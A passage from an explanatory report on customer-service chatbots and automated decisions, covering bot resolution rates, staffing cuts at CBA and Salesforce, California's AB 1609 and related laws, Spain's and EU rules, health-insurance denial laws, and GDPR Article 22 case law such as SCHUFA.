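Surveys of people who have used a particular bot give very different results. The IRS's own surveys found that 80% of taxpayers considered its chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk, whereas Salesforce reports that its customers are about as happy with the bot as with a person. The quality of the software probably explains part of the difference. Auditors found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the IRS's chatbot gave too little information or could not cope. The users also differ, because the department that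 the auditors examined deals mainly with people who owe tax or have not filed a return, and they are unlikely to be happy after any conversation with the IRS.

Data on what customers pay to reach a human would be better evidence of how much they value it than survey answers. Christopher Elliott notes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger each way for help from an airport agent, and $35 to book through an agent. Figures on how many passengers pay these fees, and for what problems, would show who values human help enough to pay for it. They would also show the limits of such a market, since passengers who can't afford $25 may need the help just as much.

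Elliott's readers describe trying to get past a machine default to reach a human. One types "representative" into the chat, several times if necessary, and usually gets through. Another spends five to ten minutes on prompts and then, nine times out of ten, reaches voicemail. A third reached a person, who repeated one set phrase and left her with the wrong date for a doctor's appointment. These readers chose to write in, so we can't tell from their stories how common such trouble is. But the phone system would probably have logged the second reader's calls as successful transfers.

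### What better bots leave for humans

Bots have probably become better at solving routine problems. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots resolved about four requests in ten and live agents about eight. Judging by Salesforce's 63%, that gap seems to have roughly halved. But this compares customers' memories of many companies with one vendor's count of its own conversations. A proper test would send similar cases to a bot and a human at the same company and have someone outside the company check the results.

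Even within one company, a narrowing gap can be misleading, because a better bot changes which cases the humans get. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 contacts are simple and take an employee 5 minutes each, while 200 are difficult and take 20 minutes. Employees solve 90% of the simple ones and 60% of the difficult ones. The company then introduces a bot that solves only simple problems:

| | No bot | Bot solves 400 | Bot solves 700 |
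|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts left for employees | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Employees' time, in minutes | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Average time per contact, in minutes | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Share that employees solve | 84% | 80% | 70% |

With the better bot, the employees' success rate falls from 84% to 70%, though they are no worse at their jobs. The bot now solves 70% of all contacts but none of the difficult ones, so a manager who compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that it had caught up with the staff.

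The table also shows how a company can cut too many jobs. The better bot removes 70% of the contacts but only 44% of the work. If the company also cut its staff by 70%, the remaining employees would have 2,400 minutes to do 4,500 minutes of work, and two-thirds of the people in their queue would have difficult problems.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a new voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs redundant. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that employees told the union calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and making team leaders answer the phones. The union took the bank to the workplace tribunal, and in August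 the bank withdrew the cuts.

Both sides could have been right about the calls, since a bot can take 2,000 a week while the total keeps rising. But even if the total had been stable, 2,000 calls a week would not obviously have justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 37.5-hour week work nearly 1,700 hours, so each call would have had to last about 50 minutes to fill their time. At 10 minutes each, the calls would occupy about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45. It conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The argument was about call volumes and jobs, and the union's statement does not mention how many callers the bot had helped.

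Salesforce made much deeper cuts, reducing its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, as TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reported. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had held about 1.5 million customer conversations and humans another 1.5 million, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. The company later wrote that it had moved hundreds of support engineers to other departments and left some vacancies unfilled, which does not account for all 4,000 cuts.

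If the total number of conversations had stayed the same, Salesforce would have about 11% more staff for each conversation that humans still handle. That would be enough only if those conversations took at most 11% longer. In the invented example, even the weaker bot made the conversations left to humans 25% longer. Salesforce says its caseload has fallen, so it may well have enough people, but waiting times and resolution rates for the cases that reach its human staff would be better evidence of that than the bot's 63%.

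In 2026, the IRS had more automation and had lost 27% of its workforce, though mostly for reasons other than chatbots. It still processed nearly 139 million individual returns, and the Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, thought it had done better than expected in most respects. But she added that "taxpayers who required assistance from the IRS often struggled to get it" (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*).

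The IRS said that self-service had let its staff help more people with complex cases. That is hard to believe for people with the most serious problems, given how few of them get through by phone. Newsday reported that callers got through 59% of the time on the main account lines, 34% on the compliance lines and 19% on the line for victims of identity theft. Those victims wait nearly two years for help from the agency. The delays began long before the latest staff cuts, so automation did not cause them, but any time it saved has not yet been enough to get most of these callers through to a person.

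## Customer-service and insurance laws: who has to ask

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how hard it can be to get past an automated system. Most of the customer-service laws let companies keep the machine as the default and set rules for how customers can reach a person, so customers still have to ask. Several American states go further for health insurance and require a clinician to make or review certain denials, whether or not the patient asks. These laws indicate which design lawmakers wanted or could pass, but they are weak evidence of what happens to people who call, especially because most are new.

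### What California's AB 1609 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several published summaries describe earlier versions of the bill, which were stronger than the enacted text in some important places.

The law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California. The April version of the bill would have covered only businesses that offered a chatbot, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The enacted definition doesn't include that condition, so a company without a chatbot has the same duties, even if the only obstacle its customers face is a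 long hold.

During business hours, the company must give customers a "simple" way to request a human on every platform where it offers customer service. Once someone asks, it must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to schedule a specific time within one business day for an agent to contact them. After that first connection, it must try not to keep them waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. It must also disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person is likely to think it is.

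The company decides whether to offer the connection or the appointment. If it works Monday to Friday, someone who asks for a human at 4 p.m. on a Friday could get an appointment for 4 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours later. A company can therefore avoid the 15-minute target in the headlines by scheduling a call.

A company that misses both targets has not necessarily broken the law, because it makes a "good faith effort" if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. A prosecutor would presumably have to show that the company's staffing or procedures were unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a customer waited 40 minutes.

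Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, because it gives customers no right to sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. By comparison, the company in the refund example saved $60 when one person gave up. The text is unclear about whether every mishandled request counts as a violation. If it does, a $10,000 penalty would outweigh that saving as long as prosecutors penalised more than about one case in 167.

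They may well penalise fewer. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the state's Department of Justice would spend at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff to enforce the law, and probably nothing if it chose not to enforce it. The first amount would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers.

The exemptions are fairly broad. The law excludes:

- services with a free option that customers can pay to upgrade
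- hospitals, when they communicate about care, billing, insurance or prior authorisation
- consumer reporting agencies, which keep people's credit files
- telephone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules
- lines that only businesses use
- failures due to emergencies or to circumstances beyond the company's control

The 15-minute target also does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law does not cover public agencies at all, so it would not help people who call the Social Security Administration.

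If Amy Pollick lived in California and the law had been in force, typing "Yes" to the bot's offer of a human would surely have counted as a request, and PayPal would have had to try to connect her or book a call. But PayPal might have argued that a free account is not a paid service. If it had ignored her, she would have needed a prosecutor to take up her $125 dispute.

### A machine default with a cheaper exit

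AB 1609 does not change who has to ask, and Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who introduced it, never meant it to. When his office announced the bill in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026), it promised that businesses could keep using automation while customers gained a right to speak with a human.

The law should lower the hassle cost of leaving the bot, which in Dukes and Zhu's model brings more people to the manager who can pay them. The gain depends on which steps in the recourse chain the law improves. In the invented example from the first section, 12 wronged people in 100 got help. If AB 1609 worked so well that everyone who asked got through, raising the third term from 0.8 to 1, the result would be:

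0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15

That is 15 people in 100. If a faster exit also led more people to ask, raising the second term from 0.6 to 0.8, the number would be 20. A human default helped 40 in the same example, even though a fifth of people failed to get through.

The law does little about the first term. Until August, the bill required the way to request a human to be simple and "clear and conspicuous". The legislature then removed "clear and conspicuous" and added that a company complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A chatbot that transfers anyone who types "agent" might therefore comply even if nothing on the screen mentions that option. The "clear and conspicuous" requirement still applies to the notice that a chatbot is not human and to the company's phone number, if it has one.

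The law does not address the fourth term. It defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the company. The agent needs no power to pay a refund or reverse a decision, so an employee at Dukes and Zhu's Level 1, with a payout limit of zero, would qualify. CalChamber had asked legislators whether any live representative would do, and under this definition the answer appears to be yes.

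### How five minutes became one business day

The time limits loosened at almost every stage. The bill's legislative record shows the main changes:

| Version | Wait for a human | Appointment instead | Total hold time | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 5 minutes | None | 10 minutes | $10,000, for a pattern of violations |
| 14 April | 15 minutes | At a later time, if the customer prefers | 1 hour | $10,000 |
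| 10 June | 15 minutes | Within about one business hour, if the company prefers | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| 25 June | 15 minutes | Within one business day, if the company prefers | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Enacted | 15 minutes | Within one business day, if the company prefers | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The appointment option probably matters more than the move from 5 minutes to 15, which got most of the attention. In April the option was a convenience for customers who did not want to wait, but by the end of June companies could use it to avoid answering. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the 25 June version, gave the new limit of one business day in its detailed description but the old one-hour limit in its summary.

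The bill also lost other duties between January and June. The statement of intent that Zbur introduced in January called for "tracking mechanisms" to check compliance, but the March text had none. The March text required companies to keep a process for complaints about not reaching a human, but that requirement was gone by April. The June version removed the Attorney General's power to write regulations and no longer required companies to tell customers how long they would wait. The bill gained the "good faith effort" wording in April and a definition of what satisfies it in June.

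In return, Zbur got a law under which a single violation can be enough for a penalty, whereas the March version penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations. The bill passed by 29 votes to 9 in the Senate and 58 to 18 in the Assembly's final vote. Given those margins, he could conceivably have kept a stricter version, though some of the votes may have depended on the concessions.

GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent* reports that Zbur told SFGATE the idea came from waiting hours on the phone to get a prescription filled. In a late change in August, however, the legislature gave pharmacies a third way to comply, by returning the customer's call within one business hour.

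### The argument over the clock

Opponents argued that the limits would raise costs and make service worse. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from an industry coalition, called the June version "significantly onerous". The coalition said rigid limits would push agents to put speed before accuracy and would make it harder for companies to prioritize urgent cases or suspected fraud. Its members wanted different rules for different industries.

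The worry about rushed agents is reasonable, but the law limits waiting and puts no limit on how long an agent may talk to a customer. Agents would feel the pressure only if the company met the target by hurrying them instead of hiring. How many more people it would need can be estimated with the queueing formula for several servers, using the earlier example of 95 callers an hour and calls that average six minutes:

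| Target | Agents needed for 95% of callers |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes (final version) | 11 |
| 5 minutes (March version) | 12 |
| 3 minutes | 13 |

Adding an eleventh agent would cut the share of callers who wait longer than 15 minutes from about 24% to about 1%. Under these assumptions, a company whose staff is already close to the limit would need about 10% more agents to meet the final target, compared with 20% more for the March target. The appointment option lowers the cost of compliance further.

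The formula assumes that average demand is steady, but in practice it varies. Eleven agents can handle 110 calls an hour, so if 120 people an hour call on a Monday morning, the queue grows until the rush ends. The Reason Foundation made this its main point when it responded to the five-minute version of the bill. It argued that companies use chatbots partly to cope with such peaks, and that the bill would make them employ more agents instead.

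Zbur responded to the pressure over timing by saying that lobbyists had at one point asked for up to an hour. He settled on 15 minutes so that people could call and finish the matter during their lunch break. On surges, he pointed to the bill's allowance for disasters such as earthquakes. Neither answer quite fits the final law. The disaster allowance does not cover ordinary busy mornings, although the good faith standard and the appointment option should cover most of them. But a worker who calls at noon and gets an appointment for the next afternoon can't finish the matter during that lunch break.

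The Reason Foundation's other criticism has held up better. It pointed out that the bill did not require companies to log or report response times, so the state would have to rely on customers' complaints to prove delays. That is still true of the final law, which also dropped the bill's requirement for a complaints process. Prosecutors could presumably demand a company's phone records during an investigation, but they would first need a reason to open one.

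The foundation prefers to measure whether customers get their problems solved. In principle that is the better standard, because it covers the last step of the recourse chain and AB 1609 does not. But a law that relied on companies' own resolution rates would reward the companies that defined "resolved" most generously. Waiting time is a poorer measure of what customers need, but it is easier to check. A legislature could also require companies to log both waiting times and resolutions, and let outside reviewers examine a sample of unresolved cases.

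Internet.Works, which represents mid-sized technology companies such as Etsy and Strava, also argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties towards all users, including those of free services. It said companies would then replace useful bots with static help pages. The enacted text largely deals with this objection. It excludes many free services, and it applies whether or not a company has a chatbot, so a company could not avoid the duties by removing its bot.

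The group's point about security is stronger. Agents often have to verify who is calling, and recorded calls can contain sensitive information, so a secure website may be safer than a phone line. The final law does not require companies to add phone support, as long as customers can promptly reach a human another way.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected in a letter dated 25 August, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), that the bill still covered services sold to other businesses. The law exempts support lines that only businesses use, but a company that serves businesses and consumers on one line would probably have to apply the rules to all callers or set up separate lines.

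The union that sponsored the bill, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, argued both that bots trap customers in loops and that automation risks displacing workers. A rule that makes humans easier to reach protects some of those workers' jobs. This interest may help explain why the bill regulates access to an agent more closely than what the agent can do, though it does not make the argument about customers wrong.

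### A narrower law for food delivery

California already had a law with the same default but different priorities. AB 578, which applies to food delivery platforms, became law on 6 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. As an analysis by the California Legislature describes it, a platform must have a "clear and conspicuous" feature for contacting a natural person, and if it uses an automated system, a customer with a concern must be able to reach that person promptly.

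AB 578 requires the visibility that AB 1609 lost, but does not specify a number of minutes. Morehouse (2026), in *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, explains that AB 578 also requires platforms to pay full refunds to the customer's original payment method instead of, say, issuing app credits. Morehouse works for a company that sells software to call centres, so has a reason to stress how much such laws demand.

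The refund rule may help more people than the right to a human does. When a dinner never arrives, the platform usually has records of the order, so a bot could pay the refund without an employee's judgement. In the refund example, paying at first contact also helped more customers than telling everyone they could escalate. A right to a human is more useful in disputes that are harder to settle from records, such as whether the food was edible.

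### Spain, the European Union and Washington

Spain also lets companies put the machine first but demands more of those that do. Under BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published on 27 December 2025, companies may use bots but must provide a human whenever a customer asks for one. The law applies to companies with more than 250 workers or a large turnover, and to providers of basic services such as water, energy, post and transport, according to Tirant's *Servicios de atención* (2025). In finance and telecoms, existing industry rules take precedence.

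The law firm Monlex (2026) advises companies to let callers switch from a menu or bot to a person at any point in the call. Customers who learn only after five minutes that the bot can't help them would still be able to reach one.

Spain's best-known target is for companies to answer at least 95% of calls in under three minutes on average. According to the table above, a company that applied this target to the time it takes to reach a human would need 13 agents instead of ten. But Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) explains that a company has effectively answered a call once the caller can give the reason for it and request personal attention. On that reading, a company might meet the target by having a bot pick up and offer to transfer the caller, who could then wait for an employee. This makes it less clear that Spain's three minutes are stricter than California's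 15, which run until a human is on the line.

The Spanish law has a clearer advantage in what it requires afterwards. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* lists a deadline of 15 working days for resolving complaints, or five when the company has charged money it was not owed, and yearly audits by accredited outside firms. Kiwa is advertising its own certification services for this work, but the audits would give regulators the regular evidence that California's law does not provide. The deadline does not require the company to decide in the customer's favour, but a company that left a complaint unanswered indefinitely would be breaking the law.

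The European Union has created a narrower right for financial services bought at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, a customer who deals with an online tool such as a chatbot or automated adviser can ask for a human before signing a contract. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases. The human must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract. Member states had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026, though Ireland was still implementing it that July.

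This right is meant to help people understand what they are about to buy, and it applies when the seller already has a commercial reason to answer. It weakens once the contract exists, when people are more likely to have a refused claim or a disputed charge. For decisions a system makes by itself, Europeans have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025 by senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice, combines access to a human with protection for American jobs. It would make agents disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and customers could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in June 2026 that federal efforts in this area had not yet succeeded. The bill would still let companies default to a machine, and it focuses on the employee's location.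 A customer disputing a charge probably cares more about whether the agent can cancel it than about where the agent is.

### When the insurer has to bring in a clinician

Health insurance laws can require a human decision without the patient having to ask for one. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. State law had already reserved such denials for licensed clinicians, so the new law mainly clarified that software could not replace them.

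Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closer to a pure asymmetric default. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Approvals do not require the same review. Texas's SB 815 of 2025 instead prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

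For the cases they cover, these laws set the first two terms of the recourse chain to 1. That is a large change, given that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorisation refusals. The reviewing clinician can also approve the treatment if they disagree with the software, an authority that AB 1609 leaves out.

Having clinicians confirm every refusal adds a moderate amount of work. Medicare Advantage insurers, which state laws of this kind do not govern, refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. At that rate, clinicians would review between 6 and 7 of every 100 requests.

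These laws have significant gaps, however. A refusal because of a billing code, a missing form or a policy exclusion is not a judgement about medical necessity, so the patient still has to challenge it. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and those employers' plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job. A busy clinician could also still approve the software's recommendation after a glance.

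A large Californian insurer may soon work under both designs. If its software classifies an operation as unnecessary, a clinician has to decide before the insurer can refuse to cover it. If the patient then calls about the refusal, a bot can answer, and under AB 1609 the patient has to request a human.

There are practical reasons for the difference. An insurance denial is a distinct event with a file and a date, and medicine already has licensed professionals who can be put in charge of it. Customer service has fewer clear moments of refusal, since a bot that keeps offering the wrong help page never formally rejects anything. But many refusals are clear. A company's system records when it has declined a refund or closed an account, and a law could require the company to then transfer the customer to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

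In 2026, California's legislature passed a similar bill for workers, SB 947. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary, the bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human would have to corroborate the decision. The governor had not yet decided whether to sign the bill when the summary appeared.

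### Early signs of compliance

The two broadest customer-service laws are too new to have compliance data. AB 1609 starts in January, and Monlex reports that Spanish companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. AB 578 has been in force since the start of 2026, but there seem to be no public figures on how quickly food delivery customers reach a human or how many get their refunds.

Companies show some signs of preparing. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building hand-overs to humans into their customer service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That makes each transfer slightly cheaper for the company using the software, though Zendesk now earns more when the bot finishes the conversation. Spain's audits are the most likely source of independent figures, while in California the public may learn little until a prosecutor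 brings a case.

The main enacted laws compare as follows:

| Law | Default | What brings in a human | Time limit | Authority of the human | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Machine allowed | Customer's request | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None required | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000, then $10,000 |
| California AB 578 | Machine allowed | Customer's request | "Promptly" | Must address the concern; the law itself requires refunds | General state law on unlawful business practices |
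| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | Machine allowed | Customer's request | 95% of calls answered in under 3 minutes on average; complaints resolved in 15 working days | No general power to change the result | Yearly outside audits; consumer authorities |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Machine allowed | Customer's request, mainly before the contract | None fixed | To explain the service | National authorities |
| California SB 1120 | Human decides on medical necessity | Any denial, delay or change on those grounds | The insurer's normal deadline | Can approve the treatment | State insurance regulators |
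| Arizona HB 2175 | Machine may approve; human must review denials | Any proposed denial on grounds of medical necessity | Before the denial | Can approve the treatment | State insurance regulator |

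## Article 22 of the GDPR in courts and enforcement

Article 22 of the GDPR has been the European Union's general rule on automated decisions since May 2018, when it replaced a similar provision in a 1995 directive. It covers refusals of loans, jobs and benefits as well as insurance, so it is much broader than the American laws on medical necessity. Its default varies with the decision. Some decisions need a human from the start, while for others a machine decides and the person has to ask for a human.

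### Two defaults in one article

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application as another example of a decision the article covers, even though the refusal doesn't change the applicant's legal position. The article may not cover smaller disputes. PayPal's bot arguably never made a decision about Amy Pollick's $125, and a court might not have considered the sum significant.

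Paragraph 2 makes exceptions if automating such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the EU Court of Justice expects those safeguards to include human intervention too. Paragraph 4 adds stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records.

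So what happens to someone who does nothing depends on which exception applies. If only consent would allow automation, there is a human default, because silence is not explicit consent. If the organisation can rely on a contract or a law, that person faces a machine default with an escalation right.

Organisations have good reason to prefer the contract exception over consent. Boardman and Lölfing point out that consent is not freely given if the person loses out by withholding it. A lender that relied on consent would presumably have to offer a human decision on similar terms to everyone who refused, so it would need the staff it had hoped to replace.

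### The dispute over paragraph 1

For years it was unclear whether paragraph 1 was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), a review of the case law, describes both readings. A minority of scholars, including Tosoni, held that people had to invoke it. The text does speak of a "right", and people normally have to exercise rights. On that reading, a bank could automate every refusal and involve a human only for applicants who objected. Most scholars, and the working party of national regulators that wrote the official guidelines, read paragraph 1 as a ban that applied whether or not anybody complained.

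Reading Article 22 as a ban fits the rest of the article better. If a company could automate freely until somebody objected, it would have little reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. Mike also argues on practical grounds that requiring people to find out about the automation and object to it would most burden those least able to do so. In the invented example from the first section, removing those two steps raised the number of wronged people who got help from 12 to 40 in 100.

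On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice settled whether a person has to invoke Article 22(1) for it to apply. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman known as OQ had failed to get credit after SCHUFA supplied information about her. When she asked how it had arrived at her score, SCHUFA gave her some data but withheld the details as trade secrets. A regulator rejected her complaint, and a German court then asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to the score. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the case by the law firm Bristows, the Court held that paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke.

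### When a score counts as a decision

The Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision itself when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that SCHUFA only calculated the probability that someone would repay, while the lender decided whether to lend. The German court in the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time.

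The Court reasoned partly that a narrower reading of "decision" would have left the applicant with nobody to ask about the refusal. If only the lender's step had counted, Article 22 would not have obliged SCHUFA to explain the score, and the lender would probably not have known how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Boardman and Lölfing question the ruling's premise. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. They also expect the test to be hard to apply, because an agency may fall under Article 22 with one customer but not with another that gives more weight to other factors. The objection about contracts seems weak, since a lender can sign such a clause and still refuse everyone with a low score. Their concern about applying the test is better founded, because the Court did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for Article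 22 to apply.

Counting how often lenders follow a credit score would not fully show whether their employees exercise judgment. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with low scores and refuses 980 of them. Its employees may have followed the score blindly, or they may have examined every file carefully and found only 20 good risks. To tell which, a regulator would have to find out what the employees looked at and whether they could have decided differently.

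The Court addressed officials' overreliance on computers long before the GDPR. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a lecture on its judgments, describes a 2006 case in which Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens. Spain did so solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database, without giving reasons. The Court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether the two posed a genuine and serious threat.

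### What an explanation has to contain

*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court held that this information must be intelligible and that its main purpose is to let people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest a decision.

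A company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision merely by citing trade secrets, but it doesn't have to hand over its full algorithm, which few applicants could use. It has to let a regulator or court weigh the secret against the person's interest, case by case. Mike notes that what the person sees may still be too limited to expose an error or bias.

A Swedish decision from March 2022 shows more clearly what makes an explanation useful. Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna, the lender whose chatbot figures appeared earlier, partly because its privacy notice listed only types of data, such as contact and financial information. The authority wanted Klarna to disclose the circumstances that always led to a refusal. An applicant learns almost nothing from reading that Klarna used "financial information". If the notice said that an unpaid debt always leads to refusal, an applicant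 who had paid every bill would know there was a mistake and what to tell the reviewer.

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for inadequately explaining its automatic rejections of credit card applications. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, the company had answered with boilerplate instead of saying how its system decided. The fine did not establish that the company had to employ people to make these decisions.

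Even very simple software can fall under Article 22. Svea Ekonomi, a lender, automatically excluded applicants based on an age limit. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman found that this was an automated decision, that age does not indicate whether a person can or will pay, and that the company had to explain its logic to applicants.

### One refusal, two outcomes

An Austrian case shows how much depends on the contract exception. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. The supplier's system had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

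In September 2025, after complaints organised by the privacy group noyb, the authority ruled differently on the two companies. It found that KSV1870 had made an automated decision, since its score was decisive. No exception applied, because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the decision, and the consumer had not consented. The authority therefore barred it from scoring the complainant for use in automated decisions without consent. Unsere Wasserkraft had also made an automated decision, but the authority accepted that this was necessary for entering into a contract and only reprimanded the supplier for telling applicants too little.

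The consumer thus had a human default towards the credit agency but a machine default towards the supplier, for a single refusal that took one minute. The order against KSV1870 protects only the complainant, so other applicants would have to bring their own complaints unless the agency changes its practice for everybody. This brings back some of the burden that the SCHUFA ruling removed. The ban applies even if nobody invokes it, but somebody usually has to complain before a regulator enforces it.

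Most people have little idea how often a credit agency scores them. In another campaign, noyb coordinated 2,440 people's requests for their data from the agency CRIF. The records showed that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, an average of over 11 per person. These volunteers may not be typical, and many of the scores probably did them no harm. But few people would keep track of 11 scores, let alone know which had led to a refusal.

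### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* describes how it cut the number of criteria from about 250 to 12 and replaced percentages with points from 0 to 999. People can now look up their data and score for free and recalculate the score themselves. SCHUFA calls the change voluntary, though commentators think the Court had left it little choice.

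A person can use the points to see how much an error lowers their score. Someone with no record of missed payments gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who missed a payment but has since settled it gets 100 at first and 152 after two years. A false entry of this kind would immediately lower the score by 164 points. If SCHUFA wrongly lists a debt as still unpaid, it calculates no score.

Someone who spots such an entry can dispute it before applying for a loan, which may be more useful than asking for a human afterwards. Disputing an entry doesn't help a person whose data are correct but misleading, for example because they missed payments during an illness. That applicant still needs someone at the bank who can consider more than the score.

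By March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new score, and the rest may continue with the old method until the end of 2028. Until then, a customer could look up a good score and still be refused because of a different one.

SCHUFA says that 83% of people stay in the same score class, while 9% move up and 8% move down. If those shares apply to all of the more than 68 million people it holds data on, about 5.4 million have dropped a class. Most of them moved only from "excellent" to "good". The simpler formula may predict repayment slightly less well than one with 250 criteria, although SCHUFA says its accuracy remains high.

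### The incentive to add a token human

Article 22 applies only to *solely* automated decisions, so an organisation can try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100,000 credit applications a year, staff cost €30 an hour, and a proper review takes 20 minutes:

| What the bank does | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An employee spends 10 seconds confirming each refusal | 278 | €8,300 |
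| An employee properly reviews the 1% of refusals that people contest | 333 | €10,000 |
| An employee properly reviews every refusal | 33,333 | €1,000,000 |

In this example, giving every applicant a token human check costs slightly less than giving a real review to the few who ask. If regulators accepted the token check, the bank would no longer need an exception under Article 22, and applicants would lose their right under that article to human intervention. They might also lose the explanation, since national courts disagree about whether the duty to explain the logic applies to decisions outside Article 22. They would be worse off than under an openly machine-first default, where they could at least ask for someone to spend 20 minutes on their case.

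Regulators and courts have developed several tests to prevent human reviewers from simply confirming automated results. In May 2021 Portugal's authority examined a university's plan to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and estimated how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that professors would make the final decision. The authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and would probably confirm them as a rule.

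Drivers for Uber and Ola brought similar questions to court in Amsterdam. In 2021 a district court accepted Uber's account that its employees had decided to deactivate the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. In Ola's case, it found that the company had automatically made deductions from drivers' earnings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further, holding that the human role in Uber's deactivations was little more than symbolic and treating Ola's fraud scores as automated decisions too. This gave the drivers a right to information about the decisions, but did not by itself restore their accounts.

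Driving for an app also raises the question of how large a decision's effect must be for Article 22 to apply. Mike distinguishes between missing a single opportunity and losing one's standing in the system. A driver passed over for one ride loses a few euros, and Article 22 would not normally apply. If the app ranks the driver lower because of a fraud score, the driver may lose rides for weeks. Many small automated steps can then add up to a significant effect.

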